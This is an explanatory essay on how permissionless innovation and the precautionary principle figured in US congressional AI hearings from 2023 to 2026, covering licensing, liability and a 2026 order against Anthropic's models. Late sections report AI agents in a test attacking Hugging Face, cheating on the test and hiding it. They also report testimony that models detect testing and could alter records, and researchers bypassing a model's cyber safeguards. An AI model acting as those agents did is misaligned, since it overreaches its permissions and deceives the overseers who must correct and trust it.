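# Permissionless innovation versus the precautionary principle in US AI hearings

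## What the two principles say and where Congress heard them

Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle are two approaches to governing a new technology before anyone knows its full effects. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and sell the technology by default, and whoever wants to restrict it must first make a strong case that it will cause serious harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules which all hold that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. The strongest versions require innovators to prove safety first. Both ideas are older than the current debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Precaution comes from environmental policy, and permissionless innovation comes from arguments about the internet. Since 2023, witnesses before the US Congress have drawn on both in arguing about AI.

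The two principles differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. Evidence about a new product is nearly always incomplete, so a regulator may restrict something safe or leave alone something harmful, and the burden of proof determines which mistake is more likely. A harmful product stays on sale if critics must prove harm and cannot, while a safe one stays off the market if its developer must prove safety and cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* relates this to ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers take more care to avoid asserting a false link than to avoid missing a real one. Some defenders of precaution want regulators to reverse that preference, since a false belief that a substance is safe can be disastrous.

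When a rule applies is a separate question from who bears the burden of proof. A rule in advance ("ex ante") applies before any harm has occurred and may require testing, disclosure or a licence. A remedy afterwards ("ex post") follows a harm. In his testimony for the hearing *White House Overreach on AI*, Thierer (2024) listed several remedies that already cover AI: product recalls, the law on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, and the common law that judges develop case by case. Permissionless innovation relies mostly on such remedies, so it does not mean an absence of law. Some rules in advance do not reverse the burden of proof. For example, a statute can require a developer to publish its test results without requiring it to prove anything.

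### Permissionless innovation

The standard statement of permissionless innovation comes from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* first appeared in 2014. In the revised edition, Thierer (2016) wrote that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". His definition includes an exception for cases where someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Other problems, in his view, can wait until they appear. He puts the burden of proof on those who favour restriction, but adds that this is "not an absolutist position" and leaves government a role.

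Readers of the first edition mostly wanted to know when precaution does make sense, so Thierer added a section on this. He thinks precaution might be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible (by which he means physical), immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychic, distant, reversible or trivial. His two easy examples of justified precaution are government limits on owning uranium and bazookas. In such cases he accepts "at least a light version of the precautionary principle", though he suggests that "anti-catastrophe principle" may be the better name. He also wants a benefit-cost analysis of the restriction and a look at remedies short of regulation.

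The book therefore contains two thresholds. The definition requires a compelling case of serious harm, and the later list requires a good deal more. Thierer does not say whether a harm must have all five features, but that seems the more natural reading, because he puts four of them in a single sentence and writes of worst cases "that meet those criteria". On that reading, the exception would seem to exclude two kinds of AI harm. A biased decision about a loan or a job may be probable without being catastrophic. The loss of human control over a very advanced system would be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how probable it is and how soon it could happen.

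### The precautionary principle

No single text defines the precautionary principle. The essay *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty definitions, not all compatible, and arranges them on a continuum from weak to strong. Two documents usually represent the weak and strong ends.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version of the precautionary principle. It applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, and it bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". It asks states to act according to their capabilities, and a government may still decline to act for reasons other than uncertainty. It does not assign the burden of proof. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, similarly describes the weak interpretation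 as the view that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. *Precautions & nature* describes the weakest versions as ones "to which no reasonable person could object".

The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the group's statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Unlike the Rio text, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. The proponent of the activity,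 "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The signatories also asked for an open and democratic process that involves the people affected and examines the alternatives, including doing nothing.

It is less clear how much the proponent must prove. Under SEHN's announcement, those responsible for an activity "vouch for its harmlessness", which sounds like a demand for certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that reading as a common misconception. On its account, the proponent must show safety up to some threshold, just as opponents would otherwise have to show harm up to some threshold, and the real dispute is over where to set it. Thierer defines the precautionary principle in its most demanding form, as the belief that innovations should be held back until developers "can prove that they will not cause any harm", including harm to cultural norms and traditions.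 It is fair to criticize that version if someone proposes it, but the criticism does not necessarily apply to the Rio version.

One position between the two principles, which the encyclopedia credits to the scholar Alessandra Arcuri, splits the burden of proof. Those who want to regulate must offer at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the developer must supply certain information to win approval. Part of the reasoning is that a firm may prefer not to investigate its product's safety if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

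A general formula by a scholar named Randall, from the same encyclopedia article, makes the positions easier to compare. If the evidence is stronger than a level *E* and the threat is graver than a level *T*, the response should be more forceful than a level *R*. Thierer's exception sets *E* and *T* high. Rio lowers *E*, keeps *T* at serious or irreversible damage, and limits *R* to what is cost-effective. Wingspread lowers *T* as well and allows a stronger *R*.

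### A hiring tool under each rule

Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applicants from their résumés. The company trained it on past hiring decisions. In an early test, the program appeared to mark down older applicants, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Under Thierer's default, the company may sell the program and employers may use it. An older applicant who is denied a job because of unlawful bias can sue, and a regulator can take action against the company if it advertised the program falsely.

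The Rio text concerns the environment, so applying it to hiring is an extension. A regulator who applied it would first ask whether age bias in hiring is a serious harm. If so, the regulator could not cite the thin evidence as a reason to refuse low-cost steps, such as requiring the company to run a larger test or employers to tell applicants that a program scores them. The program could stay on sale in the meantime.

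The Wingspread version would go further. The company would have to show, to the regulator's standard, that its program does not discriminate before any employer used it. If the regulator must also approve that evidence, the result is licensing. People often call licensing for AI models an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs.

If the larger test found a strong but not conclusive pattern of bias across thousands of employers, a regulator who followed Rio would act. A regulator who followed Thierer's definition could also act, because there would now be a compelling case of serious harm. Both would weigh the cost of the measure. The weak principle and Thierer's exception overlap to that extent, but they still differ on the earlier stage, when the evidence was thin. Thierer's stricter list of five features would narrow the overlap considerably, because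 a lost job is not a physical injury and a court can compensate for it. A model that gave usable help in making a biological weapon would fit that list much better.

### The two witnesses

Thierer wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, where he spent twelve years. He joined the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, in 2022, according to its staff biography, *Adam Thierer*. He has written on technology policy since 1991, was once president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and worked earlier for the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation.

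Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He was previously Acting Chief Technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. Much of his work on AI concerns competition and open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to use. His writing with Thierer includes a 2023 article against AI licensing.

### How the hearings work

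The majority party on a congressional committee chooses most of the witnesses for a hearing, and the minority usually gets one. The official record of the House Oversight Committee's hearing on 1 April 2025, *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), lists four witnesses and marks one of them "Minority Witness". A three-to-one panel therefore reflects which party controls the committee, not how opinion divides among people who study AI.

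Each witness at that hearing had five minutes to speak, but the written statements entered the record in full. Thierer (2024) submitted five pages of argument and twenty pages of appendices as his testimony for *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. The last appendix was an R Street essay proposing a "learning period", a fixed time without new AI rules. Thierer (2025) attached three more essays to his testimony for *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, a hearing named after a Chinese AI developer. Members can also add letters and articles to the record, and can send the witnesses written questions afterwards.

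The table lists the two men's main AI hearings. The first is a Senate hearing that *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025) cites in a footnote. A dash in the last column means the source is the witness's own testimony, which does not list the rest of the panel.

| Date | Witness | Committee | Hearing | Opposing witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Sept 2023 | Chilson | Senate Rules and Administration | AI and the Future of our Elections | – |
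| 21 March 2024 | Thierer | House Oversight (cybersecurity subcommittee) | White House Overreach on AI | – |
| 4 June 2024 | Thierer | Joint Economic Committee | AI, economic growth and governance | – |
| 1 April 2025 | Chilson | House Oversight Committee (economic growth and energy subcommittee) | America's AI Moonshot: data centers and power use | Tyson Slocum, Public Citizen |
| 2 April 2025 | Chilson | House Judiciary (antitrust subcommittee) | Trends in AI innovation and competition | – |
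| 8 April 2025 | Thierer | House Science (research subcommittee) | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | – |
| 21 May 2025 | Thierer | House Energy and Commerce (commerce subcommittee) | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership | Amba Kak, AI Now Institute |
| 18 Sept 2025 | Thierer | House Judiciary (courts and AI subcommittee) | AI at a Crossroads: a nationwide strategy or state rules | Neil Richards, Washington University (probable) |
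| 30 June 2026 | Chilson | House Energy and Commerce (commerce subcommittee) | American Global Competitiveness at 250 | Jedidah Isler, Federation of American Scientists (probable) |

The evidence for the names in the last column varies in strength. The official record labels Slocum as the minority's witness, although he is an energy specialist and that hearing was largely about electricity. For 21 May 2025, Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, lists Kak and three others, and a press preview, the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, mentions "a witness for Democrats" who can only be Kak. Richards is included by inference, because the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) shows that the Republican chair, Darrell Issa, sent follow-up questions to the other three witnesses and none to him. The evidence for Isler is weaker.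 The witness list in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026) includes Isler, a robotics company's lawyer, an official of the US Chamber of Commerce, and Chilson, and the bills before that hearing ranged from robotics and quantum computing to open-source AI.

Republicans chaired seven of the nine hearings. The exceptions were the 2023 Senate hearing and the June 2024 Joint Economic Committee hearing.

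## The argument for permitting AI by default

Thierer and Chilson make four main arguments for permitting AI by default. They argue that light regulation in the 1990s gave the United States its lead in digital technology, that rules weaken competition because they fall hardest on small firms, that regulation would end the country's lead over China, and that delay does harm that nobody sees. All four concern the drawbacks of restricting AI and leave open how much harm unrestricted AI might do. Someone could accept them all and still want rules in advance if that harm looked large enough or hard enough to repair.

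### Light rules and the US digital lead

In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025 that a new technology is either "born free" or born in a regulatory cage. He argued that the digital economy's success followed from Congress's decision in the 1990s to leave computing and the internet free. Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, he said that in 2022 the US digital economy produced over $4 trillion of gross output, paid $1.3 trillion in compensation and provided 8.9 million jobs.

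Those figures measure the size of the sector in one year. Gross output includes what firms sell to each other, so it is larger than the sector's contribution to GDP. The figures do not show what caused the growth, which would require some idea of how large the sector would have become under stricter rules. Thierer compares the US with Europe, which he says "decimated" its digital sector by over-regulating it. The comparison works only if regulation is the main difference between them.

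Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false choice" at the same hearing, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. She said the United States has invested heavily in basic science since the Second World War and has founder-friendly immigration policies, lenient bankruptcy laws and a culture that tolerates risk. She argued that these differences explain Europe's failure to produce its own Google or Apple more than its technology laws do.

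The legal scholar Anu Bradford had made a fuller version of this argument in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. Bradford attributes Europe's lag to a fragmented digital market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and less success in attracting foreign talent. The timing of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that American critics cite most often, also supports her case. The law took effect in 2018, when Google and Amazon were already giants, so it cannot have caused the gap that existed by then, although Europe did have earlier privacy rules.

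Marc Bhargava, of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, gave the best reply. He agreed with Trahan about universities and immigration, and added that Europe has 24 official languages. But he thought regulation mattered too. European AI companies his firm had backed were told to audit three models, sent their material to the auditors, and waited more than a year without a real answer.

That seems about right, and it weakens Thierer's claim to one that regulation was one cause among several. It also doesn't settle which rules did the damage. Bhargava himself credited a statute, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, with giving the internet the national framework it needed to grow.

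### The burden on small firms

Chilson made the competition argument to a House antitrust subcommittee on 2 April 2025. He drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use political influence to shape regulation to keep rivals out. Compliance costs can also keep rivals out, even if nobody intends it, because a new company has fewer lawyers and less money. Chilson added that limits on data collection favour companies that already hold a lot of data. Limits on open models would close off a cheap way into the market, since a startup can adapt an open model instead of training its own.

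He also argued that the market was already competitive. A 2024 industry map showed 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous year. The largest cloud provider's share had fallen from 33 to 30 percent, and eleven developers had built models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, disputed this picture at the May hearing. According to Hendrix's transcript, she said that a few companies own the resources needed to build ever larger AI systems, so they "play kingmaker" for the smaller ones. They control both what a startup needs to build its product and how it reaches customers. If she is right, lighter regulation would leave small firms just as dependent on the large ones as before.

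Chilson's numbers do not really undercut Kak's point, because a startup on the industry map may still rent its computing power from one of the three US companies that, by his own account, lead the cloud market. He argues that such positions erode, and points out that AMD, Google and Amazon are spending billions to catch up with Nvidia, the leader in AI chips. But that is a forecast, and Kak's point concerns who holds the resources now.

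Kak also argued that some rules would help small firms. A small company that builds on a large developer's model may be blamed when something goes wrong but lack the information to find out why. Requiring the large developer to disclose more would help the smaller company. Even Bhargava supported mandatory disclosure, provided the requirements were minimal and the government had people able to read what companies sent in.

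The concern about compliance costs is still a good one, but it matters more for how to write a rule than for whether to have one. A licence for every AI product would do much of the damage Chilson describes, but a duty that applies only to companies training the most expensive frontier models would fall on firms that can afford it.

One of his own proposals is also hard to reconcile with permissionless innovation. He asked Congress to limit general-purpose model developers' liability when other people misuse their models. This might help startups, but it would narrow the remedies available after harm occurs, which permissionless innovation relies on.

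### The lead over China

Thierer told the May hearing that the United States needs a light national framework to win the "AI Cold War". He supported this by citing a *New York Times* opinion article about Chinese technology pulling ahead, an essay in the magazine *Commentary*, and a remark by Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, that regulating like Europe or California would make the country uncompetitive.

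Hendrix's transcript includes figures from other witnesses. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that private AI investment in the US in 2024 was 12 times China's, and that the US had produced 40 state-of-the-art models to China's 15. Bhargava estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to matching the best American ones. He said models were changing every three to six months, so a company that fell even a few months behind would be far behind.

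This is evidence that the United States had a narrow lead. The argument also requires an estimate of how much a particular rule would reduce that lead, and Thierer's testimony does not include one. The reduction must depend heavily on the rule. Publishing existing test results might take a developer days, while a licensing review could take many months.

The evidence has other gaps. Heather compared only private investment, although he told the committee that China relies largely on public funding. Bhargava counted universities and immigrant founders among the main American advantages, and Kak pointed to $4 billion in cuts at the National Institutes of Health. Policies on universities, immigration and research funding could affect the US lead as much as AI rules do.

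China also regulates AI. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, noted that its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Her point was that American companies lacked the same certainty. But the exemption implies that public services had to comply, and Chinese developers still narrowed the gap with American ones. Thierer replied that China was catching up and that its system rests on surveillance and censorship. That is true, but it does not explain how Chinese companies advanced under regulation.

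The China argument is more persuasive against a rule that takes an American model off the market while a comparable Chinese one stays available. The government nearly imposed such a rule in June 2026.

### Harm from delay

The argument about delay is mainly an argument against licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's. Thierer and Chilson published their article against the idea the same year. By July 2024, the AI Now Institute staff finishing a report on the subject thought any requirement for approval before release was a distant prospect.

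The idea of an FDA-style regulator for AI came back in 2026, and Chilson and Thierer argued against it in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Their main example is the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite expert estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year.

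They explain such delays by the incentives officials face. People blame the FDA for approving a harmful drug, but hardly anyone blames it for patients who die while a good drug awaits approval. The essay calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious.

Chilson and Thierer think the problem would be worse with AI. A drug treats particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has uses in medicine, cybersecurity and most other fields, so holding it back delays all those uses. They add that a typical drug takes 10–15 years to go from discovery to FDA registration, while AI models often "come and go" in 10–15 months.

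The comparison of timescales is weaker than it looks because the 10–15 years include the laboratory work and trials needed to develop a drug, while the 10–15 months are roughly how long a model stays current. The essay does not estimate how much time a review would add, which would be the useful figure. Still, a six-month review would take up about half of a model's useful life, so a slow regulator could do real damage.

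### What the waiting buys

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, gives a different account of what takes the time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A regulator usually wants more evidence before a launch than a firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), a preliminary draft, points out that whether the extra testing is good depends partly on how useful the results are to everyone else.

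The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives this point more weight. Its introduction, by Kak and Sarah Myers West, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that the market produced little knowledge about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Kak and West see the same problem in AI, where developers have little incentive to reveal how their systems work or to show that they work well.

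Nobody can estimate how many people died waiting for propranolol without knowing how well it works, and the best evidence on that comes from trials. If firms could sell drugs without trials, some good ones would arrive sooner, but so would useless and dangerous ones, and doctors would find it harder to tell them apart. Chilson and Thierer count the benefit of getting good drugs sooner but leave out these harms. They could fairly answer that European patients had been taking propranolol for three years before the FDA first approved it, so at least some of the American delay may have done little good.

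Neither set of critics concludes that the United States should have an FDA for AI. Carpenter and Ezell think drug regulation suits AI poorly. A drug regulator reviews a particular molecule, but a model's behaviour can change whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new software. Regulators also know roughly which harms to look for in a drug, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen from large trials. For the worst AI risks there may be no usable probabilities, and testers may not have imagined some of the harms. Enforcement would also be hard, because a developer might train a model in secret or move to another country.

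The AI Now Institute reached a similar view in its report. It found the FDA's methods most useful for specific applications and warned that testing a base model for every possible harm in advance may be intractable. It also conceded that regulatory hurdles have hindered competition among drug companies, which supports Chilson's point about small firms.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules could come first. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove medicines only after they went on sale. Review before sale became mandatory in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Similarly, reporting requirements for AI might teach regulators how to test models. They acknowledge that if one of the most severe risks materialises while regulators are still learning, the harm may be irreversible.

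### The order against Anthropic's models

An official in a Republican administration revived the "FDA for AI" dispute in 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether advanced models should be released only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then softened the message by promising that President Trump would empower innovators and "not bureaucracy". An executive order in June called only for a voluntary framework. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes a framework that would give the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners.

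On 9 June the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

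The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it also said that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the result is right, the order removed an American product without removing the capability, as the China argument would predict.

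The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless requests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". However, the United States still had no formal approval system for AI models.

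The episode offers mixed evidence for the argument about delay. It caused clear problems. Nextgov reported that the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, was among those affected. OpenAI then limited the first release of three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after talks with officials, which suggests that the delay spread beyond one company.

But these costs were visible. Millions of people had been using Fable 5 and noticed when it disappeared, and Anthropic objected publicly the same day. A model that never gets a licence has no users to miss it, so the "invisible graveyard" is a better argument against requiring approval before release than against a recall. But if the order prevented a cyberattack, that benefit would be just as hard to see as a benefit lost through delay.

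### The request for a statute

Chilson and Thierer condemned the order while it was still in force. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* they compared it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk and refusing to say why. They predicted that companies would hold back new models for fear of the same treatment. They asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

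This may look like a change of mind by two opponents of AI regulation. Their essay on the FDA had proposed only milder steps: voluntary testing, standards, information-sharing and a rapid response to concrete threats. Thierer had told Congress a year earlier that many existing laws could deal with AI harms (the next section examines that claim). But a statute on frontier model safety implies that some models need rules of their own.

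The argument has changed less than that suggests. Thierer's principle always made an exception for serious harm, and a law could set out who must show such harm and how. In his May 2025 testimony, he also accepted that Congress could pass further AI rules as part of a national framework. In April 2025, Chilson had asked for a law defining minimal compliance practices that would protect companies from liability. The essay that asks for a framework still rejects licensing before release. Both men seem to have wanted Congress, above all, to limit the discretion of officials.

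Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also asks for a statute, with criteria that apply only to significant risks. He calls the government's process "a licensing system in disguise". He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but notes that under a process set up by Congress, the government would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

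Even Anthropic used similar language, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and clear. Chilson and Thierer suspected that the company would use the episode to press for the licensing they oppose. The two sides agree on procedure but disagree about whether a developer should need permission before release.

On balance the request applies their principle more than it changes it, but that depends on who would bear the burden of proof under the new law, which they did not specify. The law would put Thierer's exception into practice if the government had to present strong evidence of serious danger before it could block a model, but it would amount to the "FDA for AI" if developers had to prove their models safe first.

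## The argument for acting before harm occurs

The two sides disagreed most directly about whether existing law is enough. Permissionless innovation relies on courts and regulators to remedy harm after it occurs, so it is much less attractive if they do this badly.

In his written testimony of 21 May 2025, Thierer returned to his list of existing remedies, which includes the common law and the laws on deceptive practices and defective products. He quoted Democratic officials in support. In April 2023, the heads of four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, had affirmed their existing authority over automated systems. A year later, the Massachusetts attorney general wrote that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

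These statements show that AI is not exempt from general law, but they leave open how much of the harm the law addresses and how soon.

According to the published House record, Amba Kak answered at the same hearing that without state AI laws, consumers would have to rely on slow, costly and complicated lawsuits, and that some harms "cannot be remedied at all". She gave three examples. A system in Arkansas cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people. A system in Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after using a chatbot made by Character.AI. All three cases went to court, and the results give some support to each side.

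### How the three cases ended

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to decide how many hours of home care each person received. Seven people sued a year later, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Twelve days after the suit, a judge temporarily barred the state from using the algorithm on them.

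That order protected only the seven plaintiffs. Everyone else waited until May 2018, when the court barred the algorithm across the state because, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services website, the agency's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The plaintiffs therefore won because the agency had failed in its duty to notify the public properly before changing a regulation. That duty doesn't bind private companies, and it concerns procedure rather than accuracy. The lower court lifted its order after the agency issued a new rule, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

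The Michigan case is better evidence for Kak. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the state's system had an error rate as high as 93 percent between 2013 and 2015. People lost wages and homes, and some went bankrupt. The state repaid benefits it had wrongly withheld, but the lawsuit over the remaining damage took nearly nine years and ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. That number is small partly because a 2019 state Supreme Court ruling reduced how many people were eligible (State of Michigan, 2022). Carr reports that some of those wrongly accused still fail credit checks.

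However, both systems belonged to state governments. Permissionless innovation protects people who build and sell technology, and it does not obviously entitle a state to test software on people who depend on the state for benefits. Thierer could accept mandatory testing for government systems and keep most of his position. Kak's two largest cases therefore support a narrower rule than one covering all AI.

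The chatbot case is a fairer test of Thierer's list. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She and other families brought claims against Character.AI and Google, including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, which all fall under laws Thierer named. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and the filings contained no admission of liability.

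So existing law did lead to a settlement with an AI company within 15 months. The prospect of similar suits may also make other companies more careful, which is how remedies after harm are supposed to prevent it. But the settlement could not undo the death, and because no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to it, the next family to sue will have to prove such a link from the beginning.

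According to the House Judiciary Committee record, Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, argued at the hearing on 18 September 2025 that a federal law displacing state AI laws would also displace common-law claims unless it expressly saved them. If Johnson is right, whether the common-law claims on Thierer's list remain available depends on how Congress words the moratorium that Thierer wants.

### Trust and unforeseen harm

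Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, told the same hearing that law helps innovation because people avoid technology they don't trust. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), he credits state laws on privacy policies and data breaches with making the internet safe enough for business. Without them, he writes, people would still be afraid to give out their credit card details online.

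That example does not fit the dates very well, because California's data breach law took effect in 2003, eight years after Amazon began selling online. A better example would be the federal limit of $50 on a cardholder's liability for fraud, which dates from the 1970s and supports his general point that people take up a new technology more readily when the law limits what they can lose.

Richards also argued that many of AI's harms are "currently unforeseeable", and concluded that "Now is the time to learn". Thierer cites much the same uncertainty to argue for a learning period without new rules. He thinks writing rules would be hasty, while Richards thinks the hasty step would be to stop the states from writing them.

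This kind of uncertainty complicates both men's positions. Detailed rules made in advance are hard to justify on the basis of it, because a legislature cannot require a test for a harm nobody has imagined. A duty to report accidents is easier to justify and would help lawmakers and courts respond to whatever happens.

### The fear of catastrophe

Kak and Richards spoke mostly about abuses that had already occurred. Other witnesses feared a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Several of them testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023. In May, Sam Altman and Gary Marcus asked for licensing. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks, and asked for a testing regime. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a kill switch for any system that broke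 into other computers.

Three years later, AI agents did break into another company's computers. Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluator METR, described the incident to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on 30 September 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test that July. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

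Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the same hearing that he expected worse. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he argues that the leading companies are trying to automate AI research, and guesses they have a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. Their staff would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand the work. Misbehaviour would also become harder to notice, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to alter the records.

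Kokotajlo's objection to relying on remedies after harm occurs differs from Kak's. Kak argued that courts repair harm late or not at all. If Kokotajlo is right, nobody may know there is anything to sue over until the damage is beyond repair.

The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this argument. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but people found out, METR investigated, and a nonprofit sued OpenAI in September. The claim that more capable systems would escape notice is a forecast, and the 50 percent figure is one expert's guess.

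His evidence also counts against one of the usual remedies. The agents had apparently received some alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, and had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests. A regulator who relied on those scores might well have approved the agents.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, took a position between the two sides. Liu reports that Ohm thought existing laws might cover the incident, but only after much "confusing case law". Criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. He urged Congress to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay for the damage even if it had not been careless. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers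 and operators liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Strict liability still applies only after harm occurs. It fits permissionless innovation better than Chilson's request to limit developers' liability, because nobody needs permission and whoever causes the harm pays for it. But it doesn't work for the worst cases, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

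### From disclosure to a ban

Some proposals would not bind developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The table lists the main binding remedies from mildest to strictest.

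| Remedy | What it requires | Who asked for it | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell people when AI affects a decision about them, or tell the public about accidents | Kak (2025), Kokotajlo (2026) | Nobody has to prove safety or danger |
| Independent testing | Let outsiders examine a model during development | Amodei (2023), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2026) | The developer supplies evidence but may not need approval |
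| Shutdown power | Stop a model when the government orders it | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (2026) | The government identifies a danger |
| Licensing | Win approval before release | Altman and Marcus (2023) | The developer shows that the model is safe enough |
| Limit on AI research | Use less computing power to automate AI research | Kokotajlo (2026) | Nobody, since the limit applies to all such research |
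| Development pause | Stop advanced development until a regulator has rules | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar (2026) | The developer, once reviews begin |
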